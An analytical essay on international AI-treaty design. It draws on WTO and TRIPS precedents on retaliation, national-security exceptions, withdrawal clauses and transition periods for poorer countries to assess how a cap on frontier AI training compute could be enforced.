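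Brazil's threat had the clearest effect. The variable part of its award brought the total for 2010 to $829 million. Brazil planned to take $591 million of this from goods and $238 million from intellectual property and services. In March 2010 it published a list of 102 American products that would face higher tariffs, along with proposed measures against patents and copyrights. In April, days before the tariffs were due to begin, the United States offered a deal. It then paid a fund for Brazilian cotton growers $147.3 million a year until 2013, and a final $300 million in 2014. Critics observed that American taxpayers were now subsidising cotton farmers in two countries. But the United States also tightened its export guarantees, and Congress replaced its main cotton subsidies in 2014.

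Antigua and Barbuda, which has fewer than 100,000 people, won the right to retaliate against the United States by only $21 million a year, under 1% of its claim. The award was so small because most of the arbitrators assumed that the United States would have complied by opening only remote betting on horse races. In January 2013 WTO members authorised Antigua to suspend American copyrights, trademarks and patents, and its government discussed a website selling American films and music without paying their owners. The United States warned that this would be state-approved piracy. Antigua, which depends heavily on tourism, has never used the permission, which would by now be worth about $290 million.

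The companies still take such threats seriously. C4IP, an American coalition that campaigns for stronger patents, listed "the risk of IP-related countermeasures" among its concerns about Brazil in *Comments Regarding Foreign Trade Barriers to U.S. Exports for 2027 Reporting* (October 2026). Brazil passed a law in 2025 that lets its government suspend intellectual property obligations in response to foreign trade measures.

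### When the harm has no price

A penalty equal to the measured loss suits a case like the music exemption. The harm recurred every year and could be measured in dollars, and an error in the estimate did no great damage. A state that breaks a limit on AI training may cause no measurable loss until something goes badly wrong. Japan raised a similar problem in a proposal to reform the WTO's dispute rules. A law can require officials to break WTO rules in the future, but arbitrators count only the trade effects that have already occurred, so the winning state may be allowed little retaliation.

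Arbitrators could instead try to estimate the expected loss. If a banned training run had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $10 trillion in damage, the expected loss would be $1 billion. If the accused government put the chance at 1 in 10 million, its estimate would be $1 million. In the music case, both sides agreed to measure lost royalties and still differed by a factor of more than 34. Nobody has records from which to calculate the odds of an AI disaster. Tariffs imposed after a disaster also could not undo the release of an engineered pathogen or recover stolen copies of a model.

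WTO law has a different rule for subsidies that it prohibits, such as those that depend on exports. The winning state may take "appropriate countermeasures", which need not match its own loss. In 2002 arbitrators let the EU retaliate by up to $4.04 billion a year against an American tax break for exporters, the full size of the subsidy. The EU started in March 2004 with an extra 5% duty and raised it by one percentage point a month. Congress repealed the tax break that October. In a 2003 dispute over aircraft, arbitrators added 20% to the amount because Canada had said it would not withdraw the subsidy.

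An AI treaty could likewise base the penalty on the size of the breach. A state that broke the treaty with a 100-day run of 10²⁶ FLOP might have to give up the roughly 12,000 Nvidia H100 chips it used, worth about $375 million at the price in the draft treaty on the If Anyone Builds It website. Inspectors could count the chips, so states would not have to agree on how risky the run was.

Ordinary retaliation would also be counterproductive in an AI safety agreement. Under WTO rules, the winning state should first seek to retaliate in the sector where the breach occurred, which for AI would mean answering one banned training run with another. Drafters would therefore need to make cross-retaliation the normal response, with penalties in other areas such as trade or access to hardware.

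### Penalties in AI treaty proposals

The *If Anyone Builds It* draft has the most detailed list of penalties. When its 15-member council finds a violation, it can demand extra monitoring, make the state give up AI hardware or call for sanctions. A simple majority is enough, so neither the United States nor China could veto a finding against itself.

The draft presumes that members will refuse to sell AI chips or chip-making equipment to countries outside the treaty. As a penalty for ignoring a ruling, a sales ban would act slowly, because the chips a state already owns would keep working. A state with 100,000 H100 chips running at full speed could still complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 12 days. The ban would matter more over several years, as chips wore out and rivals bought better ones. For an immediate effect, the council would have to demand that the state give up the chips it already has.

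**Automatic suspension.** Under the same draft, operators must switch off AI hardware whenever the agency cannot adequately check what the hardware is doing, and inspectors then confirm that it stays off. No tribunal has to find a breach or calculate a loss. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran also had an automatic penalty. Any participating power could report a serious breach, and UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. A permanent member could therefore veto continued relief but could not veto the return of sanctions. Britain, France and Germany used the mechanism in August 2025, and the sanctions returned the next month, although Russia and China disputed their legality. Automatic penalties can also be triggered by mistake. A faulty sensor could shut down data centres that hospitals and banks rely on, so a treaty would need a quick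 way to reverse errors.

The agency in the draft can pause a training run, or a whole class of runs, when monitoring reveals worrying abilities or behaviour. Scholefield and colleagues would give a similar power to a network of national safety institutes. A pause prevents harm, which a later penalty cannot do, and it costs the developer money immediately. If a chip rents for $2 an hour, leaving 12,000 of them idle for a month costs about $17 million. That is a lot for a precaution that may prove unnecessary, but little compared with what a government might hope to gain from a leading model. Pauses would therefore deter companies more than they would deter governments.

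**Referral to the UN Security Council.** The draft lists an appeal to the Security Council among the steps states should normally try before using force. The Council can impose sanctions that bind every UN member, but any of its five permanent members, which include the United States and China, can veto them. Referral is also slow. The International Atomic Energy Agency's board reported Iran to the Council in February 2006, and the first sanctions followed in December. North Korea continued to build nuclear weapons under sanctions that began the same year.

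As a last resort, the draft allows any member with credible evidence of a serious breach to sabotage or destroy AI hardware in another country. In an emergency, that member could act first and answer to the council later. WTO members, by contrast, agreed not to retaliate based on their own judgment that another member had broken the rules. The draft would restore that power in a far more dangerous form. A nuclear-armed state would be very unlikely to accept an attack on its data centres as lawful enforcement.

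### Whether powerful states would care

Large economies can afford to ignore many penalties. From 1999 the EU faced $116.8 million a year in American retaliation over its ban on beef from hormone-treated cattle, but kept the ban. Large awards can also end in a stalemate. Third World Network reports that in 2019 arbitrators allowed the United States to retaliate by about $7.5 billion a year over European subsidies to Airbus. A year later the EU won the right to retaliate by about $4 billion over subsidies to Boeing, and in 2021 the two sides agreed to suspend their tariffs for five years.

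Modest penalties have sometimes worked, because they gave people inside the losing country a reason to complain. An American law known as the Byrd Amendment passed the proceeds of anti-dumping duties to the companies that had asked for them. In May 2005 the EU put an extra 15% duty on about $28 million worth of American goods, including paper and textiles, and Canada and others took similar steps. Congress repealed the law in February 2006. In December 2015 arbitrators authorised Canada and Mexico to retaliate by about $1 billion a year over American rules on meat labels, and Congress repealed the rules for beef and pork 11 days later.

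These laws benefited fairly narrow groups, and the exporters who stood to lose could lobby against them. By contrast, governments increasingly see frontier AI as a source of military and economic strength, and the companies a penalty would hurt may be the ones that want to keep training. A penalty would have more political effect if it also fell on large industries with no stake in the banned training run, such as carmakers, farmers and cloud providers that sell ordinary services abroad. Even then, it would probably not sway a government convinced that a model would give it a decisive lead over its rival.

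## Security exceptions and withdrawal

A government that wants to keep an AI model the treaty forbids might avoid any penalty by arguing that national security exempts its conduct. TRIPS allows this defence in Article 73, which the negotiators copied almost word for word from Article XXI of the 1947 GATT. The Paris and Berne conventions have no such clause.

Article 73(a) lets a state withhold any information if it considers that disclosure would harm its essential security interests. Article 73(b) lets it take "any action which it considers necessary" to protect those interests, provided that the action relates to nuclear materials, relates to the arms trade or other supplies for armed forces, or is taken in time of war "or other emergency in international relations". Article 73(c) lets it carry out its duties under the UN Charter, such as applying Security Council sanctions.

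### Who decides what security requires

Governments disagree about what the words "which it considers" cover. If the words cover the whole of paragraph (b), a state decides for itself whether its action is necessary and whether there is a war or an emergency, so a panel has nothing to review. Lawyers call such a clause self-judging. If the words cover only necessity, a panel can still check whether there is a war or an emergency. The United States takes the first view. Akin Gump's *The Conundrum of the Essential Security Exception* quotes a US submission that called national security issues "political matters not susceptible for review".

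For seventy years governments mostly avoided a ruling on the GATT clause. In 1975 Sweden limited imports of shoes, saying that it needed its own shoe industry in case of war. Other governments were sceptical, but no panel examined the claim, and Sweden lifted the limits on leather and plastic shoes two years later.

The first ruling came in April 2019, in *Russia – Traffic in Transit*. Ukraine had complained that Russia was stopping Ukrainian goods from crossing its territory on their way to Central Asia. Russia replied that no panel could review a security measure. The panel disagreed, reasoning that the listed situations are meant to limit a state's discretion, so a panel can decide as a matter of fact whether one of them exists. The drafting history supported this, since an American delegate had warned in 1947 against a clause so broad that countries could use it for commercial purposes.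 Russia still won, because its conflict with Ukraine was clearly an emergency. Neither side appealed, and WTO members adopted the report.

### Pirated football and the Gulf rift

The panel in *Saudi Arabia – Intellectual Property Rights* applied the same test to TRIPS a year later. On 5 June 2017 Saudi Arabia cut all diplomatic and economic ties with Qatar, which it accused of supporting terrorism, a charge Qatar denied. The Qatari broadcaster beIN held the exclusive regional rights to many sports competitions, including the English Premier League. That August the pirate service beoutQ began selling beIN's broadcasts as its own.

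Qatar made two main complaints. After Saudi Arabia announced measures against showing sympathy for Qatar, Saudi law firms refused to represent beIN, so it could not sue. Saudi authorities also failed to prosecute beoutQ, although the evidence pointed to operators under Saudi jurisdiction, according to the WTO panel's report, *Saudi Arabia* (2020). The panel found that both the measures and the failure to prosecute breached TRIPS, and then asked four questions about the security defence.

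The panel took an emergency to mean armed conflict, the threat of it, or a serious crisis or instability affecting a state. It did not count political or economic quarrels unless they affected defence or public order. Saudi Arabia argued that cutting all ties was the clearest possible sign of an emergency. Japan called this circular, because a state could create the emergency that excused its own conduct. The panel did not need to settle the point, since Qatar was not challenging the break in relations. It found that an emergency existed, based on the break, similar steps by other states and the accusations of terrorism.

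Saudi Arabia clearly acted during the emergency, because beoutQ started two months after the break in relations, which had not recovered.

Saudi Arabia said that its security interests were protecting its people, territory and government from terrorism and extremism. Qatar argued that this was too vague, but the panel accepted it because it required only enough detail to compare the interests with the measures.

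The panel would reject the defence only if a measure was so remote from the emergency that nobody could plausibly believe Saudi Arabia had taken it for security reasons. It accepted the defence for the measures that kept beIN from hiring Saudi lawyers, because Saudi Arabia was trying to end all contact with Qataris and had already barred them from the country. It rejected the defence for the failure to prosecute beoutQ. Saudi prosecutors could have charged the pirates without dealing with beIN or any other Qatari, because UEFA, the Premier League, BBC Studios and others had sent evidence to the Saudi authorities or the satellite operator. The piracy also harmed rights holders from countries that had no quarrel with Saudi Arabia.

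This was the first time a WTO panel had rejected a security defence, even in part. Brazil, Canada, the EU, Japan and Russia all accepted that a panel could decide whether an emergency existed, although Russia had argued the opposite in its own case. Only Bahrain and the United States maintained that the clause was entirely self-judging.

Saudi Arabia blocked the ruling by appealing to an Appellate Body that had too few judges left to hear the case. After Gulf leaders ended the rift in January 2021, Saudi Arabia withdrew the appeal and Qatar suspended its request for members to adopt the report, Egypt Independent reported. In April 2022 Qatar gave up seeking adoption, according to the WTO's *Annual Report 2023*, although later panels can still draw on the report's reasoning.

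### The American answer

In December 2022, WTO panels ruled against the United States in five reports. Four were about its tariffs on steel and aluminium, and one was about its requirement that goods from Hong Kong be labelled "China". The United States had relied on the GATT security clause, but the panels found no emergency that would justify the measures. It appealed all five reports to the Appellate Body, which had no members, and in June 2025 it doubled the steel tariffs to 50%.

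In March 2026 the United States proposed, in *Further Perspectives on WTO Reform* (2026), that WTO members adopt a formal interpretation of Article 73 and its equivalents for goods and services. Each state would decide for itself whether its action was necessary and whether one of the listed situations existed, and a panel could only record that the state had used the exception. The United States argues that litigation over security is futile because no government would withdraw a measure it considers essential. Its own conduct over steel supports this prediction. But if the argument is sound, it also weakens the case for self-judging clauses, because a state that intends to ignore an adverse ruling does not need a clause to protect it from one.

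A formal interpretation needs the votes of three-quarters of WTO members, or 125 of 166. Members were still discussing reform in late October. WTO (2026) lists four reform tracks, none devoted to security. Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions* reports that a two-day meeting of the General Council that month ended without decisions.

The Biden administration had proposed a similar interpretation in December 2024, but its version let a state that lost trade because of another's security measure bring a non-violation complaint and seek compensating changes. *The Trump and Biden Administrations' Proposals on the WTO Security Exceptions* (2026) asks whether the US proposal still includes that remedy, since the March paper does not mention it. Without it, a state could set aside any WTO duty without legal consequence. Abbott observes that if merely invoking national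 security exempts a measure from WTO rules, the rules are not particularly relevant.

### Why the clause would matter more for AI

Saudi Arabia lost on beoutQ because pirated football broadcasts have nothing to do with defence, whereas frontier models almost always do. The same model can find flaws in a bank's software or an enemy's, and in July 2025 the US Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. A government could plausibly link nearly any large training run to defence, so the panel's fourth question, the only one that separated the two Saudi measures, would exclude very little.

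The other questions would not help much either. Article 73 requires no emergency for supplies to armed forces, which include AI chips for a defence ministry. Where a state did need to show an emergency, breaking off relations would help to prove it.

Paragraph (a) could do even more damage. Governments rarely need to keep evidence secret in a patent dispute, but an AI agreement would mainly require states to share information, such as where their chips are and what the chips are being used to train. A clause copied from paragraph (a) of the TRIPS exception would let a state withhold all of it, even when no war, emergency or military supplies are involved.

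Some American writers think the United States should not accept binding limits. McBride and Thierer (2025), in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, argue that technological dominance is central to American security and that authoritarian rivals would sign an agreement and then cheat. They also doubt that any state would give foreigners the deep access to models and data that verification would require. The objection about access is stronger than the one about cheating, at least for checks on models' abilities. A limit on very large training runs depends more on counting chips, which requires less access. The fear of cheating is as much a reason to demand good verification as to refuse a treaty.

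China also treats the technology as a security matter and already disagrees with the United States about the rules for it. The WTO's annual report lists a complaint China filed in December 2022 over American restrictions on semiconductors. No panel has ruled on the complaint.

### Four ways to write the clause

Drafters of an AI treaty would have to weigh the risk that a security clause lets states escape the treaty's limits against the risk that the United States or China refuses to join without one. The judgements below are inferences from the TRIPS record and arms control, since no state has yet negotiated such a clause for frontier AI.

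| Clause | Risk that it swallows the treaty | Risk that a major power refuses to join |
|---|---|---|
| No exception | low on paper | very high |
| Self-judged exception | very high | low |
| Exception that a panel can review | high if the panel asks only for a plausible link | high for the United States |
| Narrow military carve-out with declarations | depends on how much compute it exempts | moderate |

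The Chemical Weapons Convention has no general security exception, and nearly every state has joined. But most armed forces no longer wanted chemical weapons, while they increasingly want AI. Governments can also add an exception in their own laws. The American law that implements the convention lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security, although the convention gives no such right.

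**A self-judged exception** is the clause the United States would be most likely to accept, but it would let either power exceed the limit by sending a letter invoking it. Drafters could at least require the state to give reasons. In 2008 the International Court of Justice ruled on a treaty that let France refuse to share evidence if France thought sharing it would harm its essential interests. The court held that France still had to act in good faith, and that it had broken the treaty by not giving Djibouti its reasons for withholding a file. If a state had to give reasons, other states would learn that a training run was under way, though the run could still go ahead.

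Drafters could also adapt the Biden proposal, so that each state could judge its own security needs but others could respond when it used the exception. Those other states would have to respond by restricting trade or access to chips, because letting a rival exceed the treaty's limit too would start the race the treaty was meant to prevent.

**A reviewable exception.** A panel could catch crude abuses, such as a state calling a shopping assistant a weapon. To catch subtler ones, it would need a stricter test than the Saudi panel used. Drafters could require the state to show that no model within the limit would meet the military need. The state would then have to discuss its military plans before foreign judges, which neither Washington nor Beijing is likely to accept. China benefited from review when it won one of the steel cases, but it too cites national security to justify its export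 controls on rare earths.

Nuclear inspections offer a model for a military exemption that still requires states to declare what they exempt. Under the standard inspection agreement for states without nuclear weapons, a state may remove nuclear material from inspection for a permitted military use, such as submarine fuel. It must tell the International Atomic Energy Agency how much material is involved, but need not reveal secrets about the submarine. Inspections resume when the material returns to civilian use. Australia, which plans to acquire nuclear-powered submarines, would be among the first to use the provision.

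An AI treaty could similarly let each state declare a number of chips for military use and keep secret what those chips do. The number would have to be small. The table shows how many exempt chips could complete a forbidden run in a year, given that an Nvidia H100 chip at full speed performs about 3 × 10²² operations in that time.

| Limit on training (FLOP) | Exempt chips that could reach it in a year |
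|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | about 32 |
| 10²⁵ | about 320 |
| 10²⁶ | about 3,200 |

Armed forces that use AI every day would need far more than 32 chips just to run their models. The treaty could instead exempt running models for military purposes, but not training them. A defence ministry could then run any model that complied with the limit, using as many chips as it liked, without disclosing the purpose. Inspectors would still have to confirm that the chips lacked the fast connections needed for large training runs, without learning what the chips were used for.

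This last version seems the best of the four. It gives up little, because military use does not make a model more capable. A government that wanted a much more powerful model for its armed forces would still object, and would probably look for a way to leave the treaty.

### Leaving the agreement

A state cannot leave TRIPS without leaving the WTO. It can do that on six months' notice without giving reasons, but it would lose its guaranteed access to other members' markets. No member has done so. Arms control treaties usually require a withdrawing state to name "extraordinary events" that have endangered its supreme interests, and the state decides for itself whether they have.

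| Treaty | Notice | Who has left |
|---|---|---|
| WTO Agreement, including TRIPS | 6 months | nobody |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | 3 months | North Korea, though many states dispute it |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | 6 months | United States, 2002 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 3 months | nobody |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | 12 months | nobody |
| Paris Agreement on climate | 1 year | United States, twice |

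North Korea gave notice in 1993 that it would withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, then suspended the notice a day before it took effect. In January 2003 it said it needed to wait only the one remaining day, and it tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. Under the treaty banning nuclear weapons, a state at war cannot leave until the fighting ends. This rule would stop a state from leaving when it was most tempted to, but no nuclear-armed state has joined that treaty.

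*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines these arms control and environmental treaties, among others, to work out how a cap on training compute should end. None of them sets conditions for ending the whole treaty once it has achieved its purpose. Their provisions on ending mainly cover a state that wants to leave early. Finke therefore distinguishes termination conditions, which end an agreement, from the broader category of relaxation conditions, which may raise the limit without ending the agreement.

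In Finke's view, a good relaxation condition would, in order of importance, accurately show whether the danger had fallen, leave states enough control over their own affairs, be easy to verify and have worked before. The candidate conditions do well on some of these criteria and badly on others. The end of a fixed period is easy to verify, but developers could spend the last months preparing a much larger training run. A period without serious AI accidents is weak evidence about the safety of stronger models, and anyone who wanted to keep the limit could cause an accident. A council of experts might judge the danger better, but governments could disagree with its priorities, for example if it gave less weight to unemployment than they did.

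Finke recommends that a new organisation spend up to five years drafting the conditions while the cap is in force. The precedent is the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, which committed states mainly to research and led two years later to binding limits in the Montreal Protocol. The AI agreement would instead start with limits. If the parties could not accept the conditions after five years, they could agree to extend the cap for two more or let it end. This favours any state that wants the cap to end, since it need only withhold its agreement. WTO ministers let the moratorium on non-violation complaints lapse this way in March 2026. Keeping the cap in force until the parties agreed to change it would remove this advantage, but would make states more reluctant to sign.

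The proposal also lets a state leave after extraordinary events, with four months' notice. Finke imagines a country outside the agreement, previously far behind, that obtains enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts building a data centre. The members would want to be free of the cap before that country could catch up. The fastest planned construction of a gigawatt-scale centre takes 12 months, but developers have completed one frontier facility in about four, so Finke sets the notice at four. That is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of notice periods in 86 international agreements studied by Barbara Koremenos and Allison Nau. Finke notes that the choice of four months depends on construction times staying the same, and on members being unable to foresee or prevent the outsider's build-up.

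The calculation fits a member that leaves because of an outsider, but not one that leaves to race the other members, because that member would already have its data centres. With 100,000 H100 chips, it could finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP 12 days after its notice expired. The others would have had four months' warning, which is enough time for talks or sanctions but probably not for building much new capacity. A longer notice period would protect them better in this case but leave them more exposed in Finke's, where the threat comes from an outsider.

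Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider could realistically develop frontier AI, citing the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 and the disputes over later exits. The naval treaty is a poor example, because it let any party end it with two years' notice, as Japan did in the 1930s. Leaving out the clause also would not rule out withdrawal. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state generally cannot leave a treaty that has no exit clause unless the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it. But a state can still argue that circumstances have fundamentally changed, and Finke thinks that an outsider overtaking the members might qualify. When North Korea tried in 1997 to leave the main UN treaty on civil and political rights, which has no exit clause, the UN replied that it could not, and North Korea later resumed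 reporting, but a government that had decided to build a more powerful model would be harder to persuade to stay.

For these reasons, a workable withdrawal clause is probably safer than a broad security exception. A state that withdraws gives public notice and loses the benefits of membership, whereas a state that uses a self-judged exception keeps those benefits while it trains the model. Drafters could add conditions on withdrawal. American nuclear supply agreements, for example, give the United States the right to demand the return of material it supplied if the buyer ends its inspection agreement. Chip exporters could reserve a similar right, or require that monitoring of their chips continue after a buyer withdraws. These conditions would restrain countries that import the chips but do little to restrain the United States.

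## Delays and exemptions for poorer countries

In 1994, many poorer countries had few patent examiners or specialist lawyers, and some had no modern intellectual property law. TRIPS gave them extra time before most of its rules applied.

### The timetable

The WTO was established on 1 January 1995. Its TRIPS agreement sets a separate starting date for each group of countries, and later decisions have postponed the dates for the least developed.

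| Group | Must apply TRIPS from |
|---|---|
| Developed countries | 1 January 1996 |
| Developing countries, and former communist countries reforming their laws | 1 January 2000 |
| Developing countries, for product patents in fields where they had granted none | 1 January 2005 |
| Least developed countries | 1 January 2006 at first, now 1 July 2034 |
| Least developed countries, for patents on medicines | 1 January 2016 at first, now 1 January 2033 |

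WTO members choose whether to call themselves developing countries. The UN considers income, health, education and economic vulnerability when it lists countries as least developed. The delays never covered national treatment or the most-favoured-nation rule, which applied even to the poorest members from 1996.

Article 65.5 of TRIPS barred developing countries from making their laws less consistent with the agreement during the delay. Article 66, which covers least developed countries, has no such "no-rollback" rule. It also contains an unusually strong promise that the TRIPS Council "shall" extend the period when one of these countries makes a properly reasoned request.

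Least-developed countries have won three general extensions of the TRIPS transition period as a group, in 2005, 2013 and 2021. The 2005 extension included a no-rollback condition, which the 2013 one dropped, as Yu notes. The 2021 extension, the Council for TRIPS's *Extension of the Transition Period under Article 66.1* (2021), records only the countries' "determination to preserve and continue the progress" they have made.

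The least developed countries had a right to extensions but did not get everything they asked for. In October 2020 Chad requested, on the group's behalf, an exemption for as long as a country stayed on the UN list and for 12 years afterwards, Third World Network reports. The TRIPS Council instead set a fixed end date, and a country that leaves the list before then loses the exemption that day. It must then apply all of TRIPS immediately unless other members agree to a waiver.

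### The mailbox

From 1 January 1995, Article 70.8 required countries that did not yet grant product patents on medicines or farm chemicals to accept applications for them. These countries had to store the applications, with their filing dates, until they were ready to examine them, an arrangement lawyers call the mailbox. Without it, a drug patented elsewhere in 1995 would no longer have counted as new by 2005. The eventual patent lasts for the remainder of the twenty years from filing, so an inventor who filed in 1996 and received a patent in 2006 would have ten years of protection.

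Article 70.9 added exclusive marketing rights. If the inventor had since obtained a patent and marketing approval in another WTO member, and then marketing approval in the country with the mailbox, that country had to give the inventor the sole right to sell the product for up to five years. The delay therefore protected companies that copied older drugs much more than those that copied new ones.

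India's government knew it needed a law. On 31 December 1994 the president issued an emergency ordinance that created a mailbox, but the ordinance expired in March 1995. The lower house passed a replacement bill, which lapsed when parliament was dissolved in May 1996. In the meantime the government told patent officials, through unpublished "administrative instructions", to store the applications. They had received 1,924 by October 1997, including 531 from American applicants, according to the WTO Appellate Body's *India* (1997).

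The United States filed a complaint in 1996, and the European Communities filed a similar one in April 1997 (WTO (1998)). India replied that its mailbox worked and that officials had not rejected any applications. But the Patents Act still said that officials "shall refuse" applications for medicines, so a rival manufacturer could have asked an Indian court to enforce it. India also never showed the judges its instructions to officials.

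The WTO Appellate Body held that India owed applicants a "sound legal basis" for their filing dates, and it was not persuaded that the instructions would survive a challenge in court. It rejected the panel's stricter test, which required India to remove any reasonable doubt about the applications' future. It also rejected India's argument that the panel should have given India the benefit of the doubt about Indian law, because India would then be the only judge of its own compliance. The Appellate Body ruled against India on marketing rights as well.

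India amended its law in 1999 to create a legal mailbox for patent applications and marketing rights, and it introduced full product patents in 2005 (WIPO's *International obligations and commitments*). When officials opened the mailbox that January, they found 8,926 applications, of which 7,520 came from foreigners (i-Base's *Patent mailbox opened in India*). Applicants had by then requested examination of only 2,488 of them, according to Business Standard's *Few follow up patent claims*. Many had probably filed just to keep their place in the queue.

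The mailbox duty applied even during the transition periods, so it covered the least developed countries. They asked to be exempted from it and to have a longer transition period for medicines (Managing IP's *Least developed countries ask for more time for TRIPs*). In 2015 WTO members granted both requests until 2033.

### What India did with ten years

India's generic drug industry began before TRIPS. *Post-2005 TRIPS scenario in patent protection in the pharmaceutical sector* (Dhar and Gopakumar, 2006) traces it to a 1970 law that allowed patents only on methods of making drugs, for seven years at most. In 1961 a US Senate committee found that Indian drug prices were among the highest in the world. By the 1990s they were among the lowest, partly because of price controls that India also introduced in 1970.

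The delay gave India's generic drug industry time to prepare. Its leading firms spent more on research and won more approvals to sell in the United States and Britain. They also became major suppliers of HIV drugs. Between June 2003 and January 2006, the Global Fund, which finances treatment in poor countries, paid for nearly $34 million worth of these drugs, and Indian firms supplied close to a quarter. The UN Development Programme notes that much of the developing world came to rely on Indian generics.

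Parliament also used the time to limit patent rights. The 2005 law refused patents for mere new forms of known substances, protected firms already making a drug that later received a patent, and let opponents challenge an application before the patent office decided on it.

Dhar and Gopakumar describe what happened but do not estimate how the industry would have done without the delay. They also report that the largest firms increasingly sought patents on modified versions of existing drugs and followed the research priorities of rich markets, which drew research away from neglected diseases.

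Few least developed countries had an industry that could use a delay in this way. The South Centre (2014) stresses the value of the transition period for making medicines locally, but devotes a section to the difficulties of doing so.

### Countries that did not wait

Carolyn Deere, then at the University of Oxford, compared the laws of 107 developing countries. Saez (2007), in *Disparities Seen In Developing Countries' TRIPS Implementation*, reported that Deere found no clear link between a country's income and the strength of its rules, and that some of the poorest countries, such as Niger, had gone beyond what TRIPS required. Brazil had kept many of the exceptions TRIPS allows despite heavy American pressure.

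Trade pressure explains part of this pattern. A table in *The Implementation Game*, a set of lecture slides by Deere, shows that several countries with strict laws, including Chile, Colombia and Morocco, had both faced Section 301 pressure and made trade agreements with the United States. Trade pressure does not explain the strict laws in the poorest countries. Deere's strict group has 14 least developed countries, and 12 of them belong to the African Intellectual Property Organization (OAPI), a body of mostly francophone states. The table shows no American trade pressure or trade agreement for OAPI members. The other two least developed countries in the group, Cambodia and Nepal, had to accept conditions to join the WTO in 2004.

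OAPI's members share one law, its founding treaty, which "serves as national law for each of the states" according to OAPI's *Bangui Agreement*. OAPI adopted a stricter version in 1999. It took effect in 2002 and brought the least developed members close to full TRIPS standards more than ten years before they had to comply. Boumediene Mahi, an Algerian diplomat who coordinated the African Group at WIPO, said that countries sometimes had to apply such regional decisions without a chance to discuss them at home.

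Expertise mattered at least as much as extra time for poorer countries applying TRIPS. Article 67 requires rich countries to help poorer ones draft their laws, on request. According to Saez, Deere found that most governments deferred to their patent offices, which the largest donors, such as WIPO, strongly influenced. Mahi said in 2007 that WIPO had only begun to advise on the treaty's exceptions within the previous two years. *Technical assistance as a tool for implementing and expanding intellectual property* describes a longer history in which such advice drew newly independent states into a system that protected Western assets. Deere's *The TRIPS Implementation Game* (2008) shows that the countries most involved in the TRIPS talks later used the treaty's exceptions most carefully.

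OAPI's 2015 revision has since exempted members on the UN list of least developed countries from applying its patent rules to medicines until 2033 (Managing IP's *Guide to the new patent and utility model system for OAPI members*). *Implementing the Doha Declaration in OAPI Legislation* (2024) traces the change through both revisions.

Early adoption was common but far from universal. Deere also listed 15 least developed countries with little or no TRIPS-level protection, among them Bangladesh, Rwanda and Haiti. Hold and Mercurio conclude in *Transitioning to Intellectual Property* that most least developed countries had made little progress in applying TRIPS. This may be compatible with common early adoption, since a country can copy a strict law and still lack the examiners and judges to apply it.

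### What stronger protection brought

Supporters of TRIPS said stronger rights would bring poorer countries foreign technology, investment and new medicines. Economists have tested parts of this claim, mostly in middle-income countries.

The best evidence on technology transfer comes from a 2006 study by Lee Branstetter, Raymond Fisman and Fritz Foley of American multinationals in 16 countries that strengthened their intellectual property laws between 1982 and 1999. The researchers compared each foreign subsidiary before and after the reform. Among companies that relied heavily on patents, subsidiaries' royalties for technology transferred from the parent rose by more than 30%. Higher prices for the same technology could explain part of that rise, but these subsidiaries also spent more on research. None of the 16 countries was among the least developed.

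Yi Qian (2007) examined 26 countries that introduced patents on medicines between 1978 and 2002 and matched them with similar countries that did not. Patents alone did not increase domestic innovation, which Qian measured by American patents, research spending and drug exports, but innovation did rise in countries that were already richer and better educated. Margaret Kyle and Anita McGahan (2012) used clinical trials to measure research on particular diseases. Research increased after rich countries adopted patents, but not after poor ones did. Patents in poor countries therefore did little to increase research on diseases that mainly affect the poor.

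Estimates of how much patents raise drug prices differ widely. Shubham Chaudhuri, Pinelopi Goldberg and Panle Jia (2006) studied sales of fluoroquinolones, a family of antibiotics, in India. They calculated that if patents had forced every Indian copy off the market, India would have lost about $305 million a year, mostly because patients would have paid more or gone without. Foreign companies would have gained only about $20 million. Mark Duggan, Craig Garthwaite and Aparajita Goyal (2016) compared drugs that received patents at different times after India began granting product patents. They found that a patent raised the price by only 3–6% on average and had little effect on sales.

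These results are compatible because the studies examined different policies. The 2006 study modelled the removal of copies already on sale. The later study measured the effects of India's 2005 law, which was milder because it protected existing manufacturers and refused many patents. India could write that law because it had time and experienced lawyers.

Iain Cockburn, Jean Lanjouw and Mark Schankerman (2016) studied the launch of 642 drugs in 76 countries and found that longer and broader patent protection sped up launches, while price controls delayed them. Overall, the gains from patents went mainly to countries with companies, laboratories or wealthy patients, which supports giving the poorest countries a long delay before they must comply.

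### The duty to encourage technology transfer

Article 66.2 of TRIPS was meant to give least developed countries something in return for accepting the agreement. Under it, developed countries "shall provide incentives" for their own companies and institutions to transfer technology to least developed countries, so that those countries can build a "sound and viable technological base". This is binding, but governments own little of the technology and the article sets no required amount, so a government can comply by offering incentives that no company takes up.

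Developed countries have had to report on their incentives every year since 2003. The researcher Suerie Moon counted 292 programmes in the reports filed between 1999 and 2007. Only 22% both targeted least developed WTO members and involved any transfer of technology. Many were general aid projects.

The TRIPS Council held its latest review on 12–13 November 2026. According to the WTO, members highlighted programmes that included fish farming, workshops on intellectual property, help with cybersecurity and the digitising of health records. The secretariat also presented a tool for searching the reports. This will help outsiders compare programmes, but not determine whether they still work years later.

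The African, Caribbean and Pacific states and the least developed countries have asked for an agreed list of possible incentives, including tax exemptions for companies that transfer technology and extra points in government tenders for bidders that plan to do so. The list would be voluntary, and its supporters asked the WTO's General Council only to have the TRIPS Council consider it. The South Centre reports that the General Council took no decision in December 2025. No government has ever brought a WTO case over Article 66.2, and a complainant would struggle to show how much incentive the article requires.

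### Thresholds, exemptions and havens

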